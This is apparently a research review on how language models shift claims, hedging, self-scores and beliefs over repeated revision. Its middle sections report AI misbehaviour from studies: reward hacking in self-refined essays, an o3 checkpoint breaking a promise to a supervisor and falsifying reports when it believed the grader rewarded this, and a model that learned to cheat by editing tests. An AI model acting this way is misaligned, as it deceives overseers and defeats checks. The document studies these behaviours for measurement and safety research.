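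Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Most models raised the certainty of a sentence 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Certainty changed more often, mainly upward, when the models always chose the most probable word, so random word choice does not explain the drift.

They also had each model paraphrase its own output five times. The scientific sentences changed mostly in the first round, as they did in the review loop, but the radiology reports kept changing. The share of Claude Haiku 4.5's report versions that expressed more certainty than the original rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five, while the share that expressed less hardly changed.

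Three added instructions, including one to preserve certainty, reduced the drift toward greater certainty much more than they reduced the number of errors. When the models paraphrased scientific findings with ordinary prompts, they changed the certainty of 50.6% of sentences, and increases outnumbered decreases by 1.4 to 1. With the added instructions, increases and decreases were about equally common, but the certainty of 40.1% of sentences still changed.

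Two smaller pieces of evidence also suggest drift toward stronger claims. In a preliminary test for *Paper Pilot* (2026), which describes a system for drafting scientific papers, GPT-4o-mini and another model strengthened claims in all 45 of their ordinary revisions of invented paragraphs. *SciZoom* (2026) found 22.8% fewer hedging words per 1,000 words in machine-learning abstracts written after language models came into wide use, though changes in the field or its writing habits could explain some of that drop. Together with the polish-only results, these studies suggest that the direction of drift depends heavily on whether the prompt asks a model to improve the wording or to check the claims.

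### Hedging in agent teams

Revision can also add hedges when another model orders it. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) had teams of five agents write business reports about 43 laptops, with two reports per laptop, for 86 runs in total. In one kind of team, a manager agent could send work back for revision up to twice. In the other kind, called flat, the manager could comment but not demand changes. Both reports on a laptop used the same roles, data and assignment of models to roles. The models came from five developers.

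Reports from the teams with a demanding manager contained 53% more hedging words per 1,000 than those from the flat teams (5.03 versus 3.30), and their average length was almost the same. The first drafts did not differ detectably in hedging, so the difference arose later. In the 31 runs where the writer revised its draft, the second draft had 1.95 more hedging words per 1,000 than the first. The typical revision kept 88% of the earlier draft and added softer wording and extra qualifications.

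Agachan and colleagues compared drafts within the same run, so differences between products or models cannot explain the change between drafts. But no team simply polished its first draft, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the manager's authority from the effect of making any second pass. They also counted words from a fixed list, which cannot distinguish a justified "may" from an evasive one.

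They regard the extra hedging as harmful because five AI judges gave the flat teams' reports slightly higher scores for usefulness and clarity. The human evidence is weaker. Two people each compared 20 pairs of reports and preferred the flat team's report in 21 of the 39 cases where they chose one, about what chance would produce.

### Isolating the objections

If expected objections cause defensive writing, keeping them out of the writer's prompt might reduce it. *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections* (Chang, 2026) tested this with a harness, a program that controls what each model sees and does. GPT-6.1 Sol filled every role in expanding 25 short business proposals into reports of about 500 words.

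The harness divides the work among three agents. A reviewer reads the proposal and lists specific questions about it. A filter estimates the probability that an informed reader would misunderstand or challenge each point, and by default keeps those at 50% or higher. It turns each of these into a positive instruction, such as to explain how a measure works. The writer gets a fresh prompt with the proposal and the approved instructions, but not the rejected objections. The filter can also approve likely follow-up questions for a separate section on future work.

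Chang had first tried giving the writer every objection with its probability and telling it to ignore the unlikely ones. An objection with a 10% probability still ended up in a report. This is only one observation from development, but it fits the earlier finding that wrong solutions in a prompt can influence new ones even when the prompt labels them wrong.

| Method | Defensive statements added | Unsupported facts added | Claims kept from the proposal |
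|---|---|---|---|
| Direct expansion | 59 | 2 | 80.35% |
| "Avoid defensive writing" | 7 | 51 | 78.19% |
| Harness | 2 | 0 | 93.12% |

A plain ban removed most of the defensive statements, but the writer added 51 unsupported facts. The harness avoided both problems and kept more of the original claims. Chang also tried a single sentence telling the writer that it need not consider doubts or claims absent from the proposal, which worked about as well as the harness. With it, the writer added one defensive statement and kept 487 of 509 claims (95.7%). The harness may still be worth the extra work when some objections deserve an answer, since the one-sentence instruction tells the writer to disregard all of them.

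A single AI assessor produced these figures, and Chang developed the instructions on the same 25 proposals used for the final test. The writer was expanding short drafts, so the test does not show whether the harness would keep qualifications from building up over several rounds of revision.

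## Revision toward a higher score from the model's own grader

A revision loop can drift toward whatever its grader rewards, such as the added caveats described in the previous section. In many loops, the same model writes and scores the drafts, so the score can rise over several rounds even if the drafts don't improve.

### Selection on noisy scores

Suppose a model writes five equally good drafts, and its grader scores each one with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1 point. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest score is on average 1.16 points too high. This rises to 1.54 points with ten drafts and 2.07 with 32.

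Some revision loops keep a new draft only if it scores higher than the current one. If every draft is equally good, the kept score is too high by an average of 0.56 points after one round, 1.27 after five and 1.59 after ten. On a graph, the drafts would seem to improve quickly and then level off, but the score would drift upward only because the loop keeps drafts that the grader happened to score too high.

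Drafts usually differ in quality, and then part of the gain is real. If quality and grading error are independent and bell-shaped, the real share is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of grading error)

If draft quality and grader error each have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best-scored of five drafts will on average score 1.64 points above average but be only 0.82 points better. Scoring that draft a second time would expose the gap, because the second score would average only 0.82 points above average.

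This check works only when the grader makes a fresh error each time. A grader that always overrates long answers will overrate the same draft again. Selection then changes the text as well as the score:

average shift in a feature = i × r × s

Here s is the standard deviation of the feature across drafts, r is its correlation with the score, and i is the number of standard deviations by which the chosen score exceeds the average (1.16 for the best of five). If draft lengths have a standard deviation of 100 words and a correlation of 0.3 with the score, the chosen draft is about 35 words longer than average. If the next five drafts vary around that one in the same way, the next choice adds about 35 more. If the correlation were zero, length would vary from round to round with no consistent direction.

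### When the writer grades itself

A model that often writes a certain kind of sentence may also score that kind of sentence highly. And if it misunderstands a source text, it may both mistranslate the text and overlook the mistake. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, call the tendency to favour one's own output self-bias, and measure it as

self-bias = average of (model's score for its own output − true score)

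An average of zero can hide lopsided errors, so they also calculate the distance skewness of the errors x:

distance skewness = 1 − Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / Σ|xᵢ + xⱼ|

The sums cover all pairs of errors. The result is 0 if the errors are symmetric around zero and 1 if the model overrates every output by the same amount. Suppose a model overrates one translation by four points and underrates four others by one point each. Its self-bias is zero, but its distance skewness is 1 − 40/64, or about 0.38.

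Xu and colleagues tested six models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini, LLaMA2 7B, Mixtral and a DeepSeek model. The models translated Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English, wrote texts that included about 30 given concepts, and worked on mathematics problems. Each model revised its answers for up to ten rounds, keeping a revision only if it gave that revision a higher score. Self-bias grew over the rounds in all three tasks.

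The concept task offers the clearest comparison because a program can check whether every concept appears. The share of GPT-3.5's texts that included every concept rose from about 2% to about 20% around the fifth round, then levelled off. The model's own estimate of coverage rose much faster.

Translation scores ran from −25 to 0, with one point deducted for each minor error and five for each major one. Most of the "true" scores came from an automatic metric that compares each translation with a reference. Between the first draft and round ten, self-bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4, from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5, whose bias had little room left to grow on this scale. As a check, a graduate student scored a sample of 50 Yoruba examples by hand and found no measurable improvement in the translations.

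In one example, the reference translation described "4-month-old mice" that used to be diabetic, but GPT-4's first draft described four rats that had developed diabetes. Its first revision replaced "At this point" with "Currently", and its second used "Presently". The human scores for the three versions were −11, −12 and −11, while GPT-4's own scores were −11, −10 and 0. The 0 means that GPT-4 found no errors in the second revision, although the mistranslation was still there.

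### Selection or shared taste

The self-bias in the first drafts cannot come from selection, because selection begins only with the first revision. Its later growth is harder to interpret, because keeping only higher-scored revisions would inflate the scores even if the grader had no preference for its own work.

Xu and colleagues separately tested the effect of selection without critique or rewriting. Three models each translated the same Yoruba sentences several times, scored their own translations, and picked the highest-scoring one for each sentence.

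| Translations to choose from | Expected inflation from noise alone, in standard deviations | Self-bias: DeepSeek | Self-bias: Mixtral | Self-bias: LLaMA2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 14.8 | 12.4 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 16.1 | 10.1 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 19.8 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 18.0 | 16.9 | 20.7 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

Self-bias generally rose with the number of translations, as expected if selection favors scores that are high by chance. A preference for particular errors would produce a similar rise, so the two explanations cannot be distinguished from the table. Scoring the selected translations again would help, because only the random part of the inflation would disappear.

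An experiment with translations from a separate system gives better evidence of shared taste. GPT-4 and Gemini at first scored these translations lower than the reference-based metric did. GPT-4, Gemini and GPT-3.5 then each paraphrased the translations in their own style, and all three overrated the paraphrases more than they had the originals. According to Xu and colleagues, the models scored the paraphrases as improvements although quality had mostly fallen. However, the metric rewards similarity to a reference, so it may penalise a good paraphrase for using different words.

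The higher scores reflected some real improvement, since an automatic measure of fluency and understandability also rose over the rounds for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini. But a sentence can become more fluent while its meaning stays wrong, and a grader that cannot check the meaning may still score it higher.

All three models improved over five rounds when Xu and colleagues replaced the models' own feedback with more accurate feedback from a program. The program had access to the reference translation and reported the place, type and severity of each error, but not the correction. In the diabetic mice example, the human score rose from −11 to −2 and then to −1. The improvement shows that poor feedback had limited the earlier revisions, but the method is not a practical remedy because a real user rarely has a reference translation.

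### Essays that please the grader

The revision loop in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) replaced each draft with the next regardless of score, so selection on noise cannot explain the results. The results are an example of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score on a measure without achieving what the measure is supposed to track.

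Pan and colleagues began with 23 personal essays that students wrote for college applications. One copy of a model scored each essay on a ten-point scale and suggested changes, then another copy rewrote it, and the process ran for five rounds. GPT-3.5 filled both roles in one set of runs and GPT-4 in the other. The researchers also recruited 23 people with humanities backgrounds to score the essays by the same rubric. Three people scored each essay, and nobody saw two versions of the same one.

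With GPT-3.5, the model's scores and the human scores started out similar, but the model's scores then rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. On depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one round or declined toward the end.

A sample run shows how following a critic's request can raise the score that the same critic gives. The feedback from GPT-3.5 was to reflect more on how the experience had shaped the student's leadership style. The rewrite ended with two new sentences saying that the experience had shaped the student's understanding of leadership and influenced their leadership style. The score for depth rose from 7 to 9. In the next round the writer returned the essay unchanged, but the score for detail fell from 9 to 7, so the grader's scores also varied when the text did not.

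The model's preference for its own style does not fully explain why it scored the essays higher than human readers did. When Pan and colleagues gave the same essays to a copy of GPT-3.5 without the earlier rounds in its context, its scores stayed close to the human ones. If the preference were the whole cause, this copy should have overrated the essays too, so something in the conversation was raising the scores.

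Pan and colleagues varied how many earlier rounds the writer and the grader could each see. The gap was clear when both saw one earlier round, and larger when both saw three. When one saw a single round and the other saw three, the gap was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that a shared history leads the writer and the grader to misread the rubric in the same way.

This also counts against the simpler explanation that a grader raises its scores when its history shows the writer following its advice. Three rounds of history could show this to the grader whether or not the writer had the same history. But each combination had only 23 essays, so the gap may have shrunk without disappearing. The finding about the fresh grader is more useful for anyone running a loop, because using one takes little extra work.

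Larger or stronger models did better in both studies. GPT-4's scores were also higher than human scores in the middle rounds of essay revision, but the human scores rose later and the gap narrowed. In Xu and colleagues' translation task, self-bias levelled off after about five rounds for the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA2 but kept growing for the 7- and 13-billion versions. The studies show how a loop can inflate its own score, but all these models are now old, so the numbers are a poor guide to how much inflation to expect from a current model.

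### Selection during training

A model's own preferences, or those of another grader, can also influence its training. A revision loop changes only the text, but training changes the model, so drift during training means a change from one checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to the next.

*Value Dynamics*, a five-week course project, tested whether selection predicts this kind of drift. It used two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, fine-tuned to show a trait, either favouring risky gambles or describing their own code as insecure. In each round, the model wrote six answers to each prompt, a judge kept two, and the model trained on those. The project predicted the difference between the kept answers and all six by multiplying the answers' spread by the correlation between the judge's preferences and the trait.

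This is the formula for selection among drafts with i set to 1. That is a close approximation, since keeping the best two of six drafts gives an i of about 0.95 when scores follow a bell curve. Using only first-round measurements, the project predicted the trait's final level with an average error of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.431 when assuming no change.

Chance could still change the direction. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, some moved up and others down, because the judge's agreement changed as the answers changed. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on scores it gave itself and saw even more variety across sixty runs, all with the same starting model and the same prompts in the same order. Some of the resulting models claimed human-like feelings, one praised its own answer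 as "a full Band 10/10", and others produced strings of hyphenated words. Rewarding answers that the model scores highly does not by itself determine what those answers will be like.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses the same question for reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewards a model's outputs and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, wrote it with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their framework, trait selection decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It is meant to give researchers quantities they can compare and test, in place of qualitative arguments about why misaligned traits spread.

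One such argument concerns reward-seeking, the tendency of a model to act on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A habit such as always adding a summary may earn reward in only a few kinds of task, but working out what the grader rewards can earn it in nearly all of them. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more diverse training therefore makes reward-seeking more likely, even when it starts out rare.

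### Opposed beliefs about the grader

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because graders usually reward what users and developers want, so a model that seeks a high score usually behaves like one that tries to help the user. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by giving copies of a model opposite beliefs.

One copy of the model was fine-tuned on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which stated that the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer another. A second copy was fine-tuned on documents that stated the reverse. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If the model follows the grader, each copy writes in the style that its documents said the grader rewards, and if it follows users, each copy writes in the other style. Tests for sycophancy use the same logic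 when they have a user argue for each answer in turn.

Changing only the model's beliefs about the grader would not have been enough. In early tests, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a coding style and inferred that the leadership would want it too. Stating the preferences in the prompt also causes problems, because models may recognise that they are being tested. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and submitted the code that users were said to prefer.

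Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They paired the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional EU laws, and paired those three with one another. The pull toward the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The pairs without the grader changed comparatively little, so later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents contained.

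In a second experiment, the documents put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then complete a coding task that it could finish only by breaking the promise.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
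|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The log-odds of a rate p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Højmark and colleagues prefer this scale for coding styles because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

The late checkpoint broke promises about as often before reading any of the documents, so the 87% does not mean that the documents taught it to. Its behaviour changed because it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report, also produced a small gap for the early checkpoint and a much larger gap for the late checkpoint.

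The method also gave sensible results on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks, and it had learned to cheat by editing the tests. This version followed the grader's preferred style far more than the original did, with the average gap on short programming tasks rising from 33 to 86 percentage points. The same kind of training raised the gap for another model, Kimi K2.5, only from 2 to 15 points.

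The o3 trend comes from a single training run and may not hold for others. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not replicate the effect on OLMo 3, which has public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. OLMo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed the model's beliefs strongly enough; Højmark and colleagues had to revise their own documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably.

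None of these training experiments measured how drafts change over repeated revision. A model that has learned to follow graders might also revise its drafts to suit whatever it believes will score them. To test this with the same method, researchers could have the two copies revise the same first drafts for several rounds without telling them what the grader rewards. If the drafts moved steadily apart, each toward what that copy believes its grader rewards, the drift would come from the copies' beliefs about their graders.

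## Testing for predictable belief change when the right answer is unknown

When revision moved the bill forecast from 60% to 50%, we could call the change harmful because the example fixed the right answer at 60%. A real forecast about next year's vote has no answer to compare it with yet, and a question about values may never have one. Even without a known answer, a forecast is too high if the forecaster can already tell that more thinking will lower it.

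### A rule about expected changes

Suppose a forecaster gives a claim H the probability P(H) and is about to see some evidence e. For each possible e, the belief afterwards will be P(H | e). The expected future belief is the average of these, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each e is:

Σ_e P(e) P(H | e) = Σ_e P(H, e) = P(H)

The law of total expectation makes the expected future belief equal to the present one. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale, and the rule is the martingale property.

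Suppose a committee is about to vote on the bill. The forecaster thinks a favourable vote is as likely as an unfavourable one, and would move to 80% after the first and 40% after the second. The average is 60%, which is today's forecast. A forecaster who expected to end up at 50% on average would have to lower the forecast to 50% now.

The property allows changes that are large or much more likely in one direction. For example, a forecast of 90% might have a 90% chance of rising to 95% and a 10% chance of falling to 45%, and the average would still be 90%. The property forbids an average change that can be predicted from the current belief, such as confident forecasts reliably becoming more confident. People seem to break this rule as well. The essay *polarization is not standard bayesian* argues that ideological sorting makes people's beliefs change in predictable ways.

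### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn the rule into a test. They collect pairs of beliefs, one from before some reasoning (the prior belief) and one from after it, and fit a straight line:

change in belief = intercept + M × prior belief

The slope M, called the Martingale Score, is the covariance of the change in belief and the prior belief, divided by the variance of the prior belief. Its expected value is zero for a reasoner who obeys the martingale property. He et al. interpret a positive slope as belief entrenchment, a tendency to update further in the direction one already leans, regardless of the evidence.

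The invented figures below show what three different loops might do to the same five forecasts.

| First belief | After an entrenching loop | After a loop with a pull toward 50% | After a loop that adds 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 29% | 30% |
| 40% | 37% | 43% | 50% |
| 50% | 48% | 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 61% | 57% | 70% |
| 80% | 88% | 71% | 90% |
| **Slope M** | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| **Intercept** | −10 points | +15 points | +10 points |

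In the entrenching loop, the changes are −4, −3, −2, +1 and +8 points, which average zero. The first beliefs differ from their average by −30, −10, 0, +10 and +30. The products of each change and its matching difference add up to 400, and the squared differences add up to 2,000, so the slope of the fitted line is 400 / 2,000 = 0.2. The line predicts that a belief of 80% will rise by 6 points and a belief of 20% will fall by 6.

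The loop with a pull follows the earlier pull equation with k = 0.3, so its slope is −k, or −0.3. A loop that pulls every forecast toward one resting point therefore has a negative score, while entrenchment spreads forecasts apart.

The last loop raises every forecast by 10 points, a completely predictable change, but its slope is zero. The shift appears only in the intercept. A loop that made every answer a little more cautious would also pass the test, so researchers need to report the average change alongside the slope. The intercept also matters when the slope is positive. With a slope of 0.2 and an intercept of zero, even a belief of 20% would rise, moving toward 50% rather than away from it. A positive slope shows entrenchment only if the line crosses zero near 50%, so that beliefs above that point rise and beliefs below it fall.

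### Six models reasoning and debating

He et al. tested six models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout. The models answered forecasting questions from the sites Metaculus and Polymarket, judged contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and used a paper's abstract and reviews to decide whether a machine-learning conference should accept it.

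The model reasoned step by step (chain of thought) in 54 setups, and two copies of it debated opposite sides in the other 54. Each setup used either no system prompt, one with a warning that the model might be wrong, or one with an instruction to argue only for its existing belief. GPT-4o acted as the judge, reading the text and giving a probability after each step.

With chain of thought, the slope was positive in 51 of the 54 setups.

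| Domain | Average slope, chain of thought | Significantly positive slopes, chain of thought | Significantly positive slopes, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 15 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Contested opinions | 0.103 | 18 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Paper review | 0.086 | 15 of 18 | 11 of 18 |

These slopes are for a single step, so small ones can add up. If the line crossed zero at 50% and the slope stayed at 0.037, a belief of 60% would grow to about 62% in five steps. With a slope of 0.103, it would reach about 66%.

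The average slope reported for paper review seems to have been calculated without minus signs, since the 18 published slopes average 0.057 with them. All three negative slopes came from paper review with the prompt to argue only for the existing belief, which should have produced the most entrenchment. In forecasting, the prompts worked as intended. The average slope was 0.062 with the prompt to argue only for the existing belief, 0.031 with no prompt and 0.018 with the prompt that encouraged doubt.

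Debate may reduce entrenchment in forecasting, where none of its 18 slopes differed significantly from zero and 12 were negative. But these estimates were imprecise. DeepSeek R1's slope of 0.056 in one set of debates was not significant, even though its smaller slope of 0.012 in one chain-of-thought setup was significant. In paper review, the average slope was higher for debate (0.143) than for chain of thought (0.057).

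DeepSeek R1 showed less entrenchment overall than the other five models. Its developers used reinforcement learning to train it to reason at length. Most leading models are now trained this way, so the results for the other five may not generalize well to current models.

### Whether entrenchment makes forecasts worse

He et al. also compared the absolute value of the slope with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Setups with larger slopes had higher, and therefore worse, Brier scores. In chain-of-thought forecasting, a slope of zero corresponded to a score slightly below 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time, while a slope of 0.04 corresponded to a score above 0.25. The link remained when they controlled for factors such as the model and the prompt, but they did not demonstrate it for paper review on its own.

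They conclude that entrenchment harms accuracy. This is plausible here because the forecasts were hardly better than guesses, and moving an uninformative forecast away from 50% raises its expected squared error. But the same movement can make better forecasts more accurate, as it did when Alur and colleagues pushed their overcautious forecasts away from 50%. Such a correction would normally produce a positive slope.

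A predictable change shows that the earlier and later beliefs are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. If the model was too cautious at first, its first answer should be more confident, and preventing the later change would just leave it too cautious.

### Reading beliefs from a text

The steps in this study were paragraphs of a single answer or turns in a debate, not rounds of critique and rewriting. This matters because a model may settle on a conclusion early and then present its arguments one paragraph at a time. A reader would then grow steadily more confident even if the model's own belief never changed.

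The judge was in the position of that reader. It was told to give its own assessment after each step, "as an independent third-party observer". The slopes may therefore partly reflect how GPT-4o responds to a one-sided argument. The judge also received all the steps at once. It was told to use only the text up to the step it was assessing, but later steps could still have influenced the probabilities it gave for earlier ones.

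Two people rated small samples, and their ratings correlated with those of the judge, GPT-4o, at 0.88 and 0.72. This is good evidence that the judge read the text much as a person would, but people can also respond to one-sided arguments. A test of self-revision would be cleaner if a fresh copy of the judge read each draft without seeing the others.

### Errors in the prior belief

Noisy readings push the slope downward. If a judge reads the prior belief as five points too high, the measured change is five points too low, so high readings tend to come before apparent falls. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, show that if the errors are independent and have variance σ², then in large samples

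measured slope = (C − σ²) / (V + σ²)

where V is the variance of the true prior beliefs and C is their covariance with the true changes. Suppose the true beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points and the errors have one of 5. A rational reasoner, for whom C is zero, would have a measured slope of −25 / 425, or about −0.06. A reasoner with a true slope of 0.037 would have a measured slope of about −0.02 and would seem not to be entrenched at all.

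When Akke and colleagues simulated a perfectly rational agent and added noise to the readings of its beliefs, the ordinary slope was −0.035. Their correction brings in the reading from one step earlier:

corrected slope = covariance(change, earlier reading) / covariance(prior belief, earlier reading)

The error in the earlier reading is unrelated to the errors in the two later ones, so it does not bias the result. The simulated agent's corrected slope was 0.002, not significantly different from zero.

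Independent errors therefore cannot explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found, and the true slopes may have been higher. But their judge's errors may not have been independent. A judge that reads a whole chain at once might overestimate every belief in it by the same amount. This error cancels out of the change in belief, so it would shrink the slope toward zero without making it negative.

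### Whose expectations the rule concerns

The martingale property concerns what a reasoner expects to happen, which can differ from what does happen. In *Tests of Bayesian Rationality*, Molavi (2021) describes a rational observer whose belief always rises, from 50% to 80% in a quarter of cases and to 100% in the rest. This is consistent with Bayes' rule if the observer also expected, with a probability of about 44%, a signal that would rule the claim out but in fact never comes. The observer draws the correct conclusion from each piece of evidence but is wrong about how the evidence arises.

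He et al. cite Molavi for the claim that the martingale property defines Bayesian rationality. Molavi's main result is that an outsider who knows nothing about a person's assumptions can almost never prove the person is not Bayesian. A test that pools many questions averages over what actually happened, so passing it also requires correct beliefs about how evidence arises. When a reasoner fails such a test, either the updating or those beliefs may be at fault.

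The objection is weaker when a model reasons without outside evidence. The only new "signals" are then the model's own arguments, so the objection holds only if the model was wrong about the arguments it was about to produce.

### When new evidence arrives

Akke and colleagues applied the corrected score to newer models that received data in every round. In each of ten rounds, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 chose a batch of chemistry or biology experiments and then received the results. GPT-5-mini read their reasoning and estimated the probability each model assigned to a given option, such as a particular solvent, being part of the best combination.

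The slopes were negative at every step, whether or not the prompt revealed what the experiments were about. The first results moved beliefs about three times as far as later results did on average. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models overreacted to new data and were not entrenched. The slope could also be negative at the first step because the data corrected overconfident starting beliefs, but this explains the later slopes less easily.

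They found the same pattern with a second measure, from Augenblick and Rabin's *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. On average, a rational reasoner's uncertainty must fall by as much as their beliefs move. For a yes-or-no question, movement is the squared change in the probability p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p). If the bill forecast goes from 60% to either 80% or 40%, the movement is 0.04. Uncertainty goes from 0.24 to either 0.16 or 0.24, an average fall of 0.04. A forecast that keeps alternating between 50% and 60% accumulates movement without becoming more certain. In the experiments, beliefs moved more than uncertainty fell.

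*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) notes that researchers can use this test without knowing how the evidence arises. It can still miss a uniform shift, however. For yes-or-no questions, the excess movement in one step equals the average of

change × (1 − 2 × prior belief)

If every belief rises by 10 points and the first beliefs average 50%, this comes to zero.

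Researchers who know how strong each piece of evidence is can compare each change in a model's beliefs with the change Bayes' rule requires. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) did this and found that all the models it tested changed their beliefs too little, although larger models followed the rule more closely. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models playing games against an opponent followed Bayes' rule less closely as the interaction went on.

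The two studies therefore report opposite errors, with entrenchment when models reasoned without new data and overreaction when they received a few noisy results at a time. Akke and colleagues suggest that this difference in evidence matters, but the studies also used different models, tasks and corrections for noise. These tests also do not show whether an agent's prior belief influences how it chooses to analyse data.

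### Beliefs that shift as context accumulates

A long conversation or a revision loop also fills the prompt with earlier text, which can change a model's beliefs even if it contains no new evidence. In *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row with their earlier answers in the prompt. A model that satisfied the martingale property would give each option the same average probability throughout. In an example with Llama, the averages shifted over about the first five answers and then levelled off.

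This is drift, but Kim and colleagues measured it as the distance between sets of probabilities, so their main results do not show whether beliefs moved toward any particular kind of answer. Reducing drift also did not always improve the beliefs. Adding five independently sampled answers to the prompt reduced drift and, on commonsense questions, raised Llama's accuracy from 50% to 78%, the same accuracy as when the researchers asked each question only once. But the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.13 to 0.20.

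*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested 12 models as judges of code, online comments and meals. Each model judged an item either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts that were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split. Earlier verdicts shifted the probability of a given answer by about five percentage points on average, and 50 had no more effect than five. In standardised terms, the shift was about twice as large for items on which the model had been unsure as for the others.

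According to Temkit, even a balanced history moved verdicts toward "no". But under the paper's own formula, the negative result for balanced histories means "no" became less common. In a follow-up with two of the models, mostly-"yes" and mostly-"no" histories both raised the probability of "yes". The shift from the no-history baseline seems real, but its direction is unclear. If all histories do favour the same verdict, a slope of zero could hide such a general shift.

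Changes are larger when someone argues with the model. In Geng, Chen and colleagues' *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 changed its stated position on 54.7% of moral and safety questions after debating another model, and on 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it with information. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 were 24.9% and 27.2%. Stated positions changed mostly early in the conversations, while the models' choices of action kept changing over ten rounds.

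Reading produced smaller changes. After reading long political texts, models changed 6.7% to 27.2% of their answers to survey questions, with Grok 4 changing the most. After doing their own web research, they changed 1.7% to 10.8%.

These percentages count changed answers, so they would be the same whether all the changes went one way or cancelled out. The main results also don't include how often answers change when the model is simply asked again, so that rate can't be subtracted. Geng and colleagues also measured direction by scoring agreement from 0 to 100 and counting movement against the model's initial stance as positive. GPT-5 moved an average of 29 points against its initial stance in debates. But its opponent was arguing for the other side, so this shows that GPT-5 yields to argument and doesn't establish whether accumulated text alone moves answers in a particular direction. Random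 variation may also contribute, because an answer that starts at 95 has much more room to fall than to rise.

*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tested how well seven older models keep track of a user's changing beliefs over 10 to 50 simulated sessions, which is different from testing whether the models' own beliefs drift. In sessions without new evidence, its drift score compares the direction of change in the model's estimate with that in the user's belief. If the user's belief does not change, the formula gives a perfect score of 1 whatever the model does. If the belief changes slightly, a model that follows the change correctly gets a lower score. The published scores, from 0.57 to 0.81, are therefore hard to interpret.

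Another of their measures, which is more useful, is the share of sessions with new evidence in which the model's estimate changed noticeably, minus the share of sessions without new evidence in which it did. When the models could look up earlier sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63 and GPT-4o 0.42, so both responded more to evidence than to conversation alone. But the measure counts changes in either direction, so it cannot show which way the estimates moved when there was no new evidence.

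## When agents analyse data and reach the expected conclusion

The belief tests in the previous section mostly give the model its evidence. An agent that analyses data also chooses which evidence to produce. It fits a statistical model, looks at the result, and either reports it or tries another model. This is a form of self-revision, and the choice of when to stop can push the conclusion in one direction even if every analysis is reasonable.

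Suppose a dataset allows many defensible analyses, and 30% of them suggest that a chemical is harmful. One agent expects harm, so it tries up to five analyses and stops at the first that suggests harm. If the results are independent, it will report harm 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% of the time. A second agent expects no harm, so it also tries up to five but stops at the first that suggests no harm. It will report harm only if all five suggest harm, which happens 0.3⁵ = 0.2% of the time. Analyses of the same dataset tend to agree more than independent ones would, so the gap would usually be smaller.

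Statisticians call the branching choices in a data analysis the garden of forking paths. An analyst can follow a biased path without meaning to, because each choice may seem sensible given the results so far.

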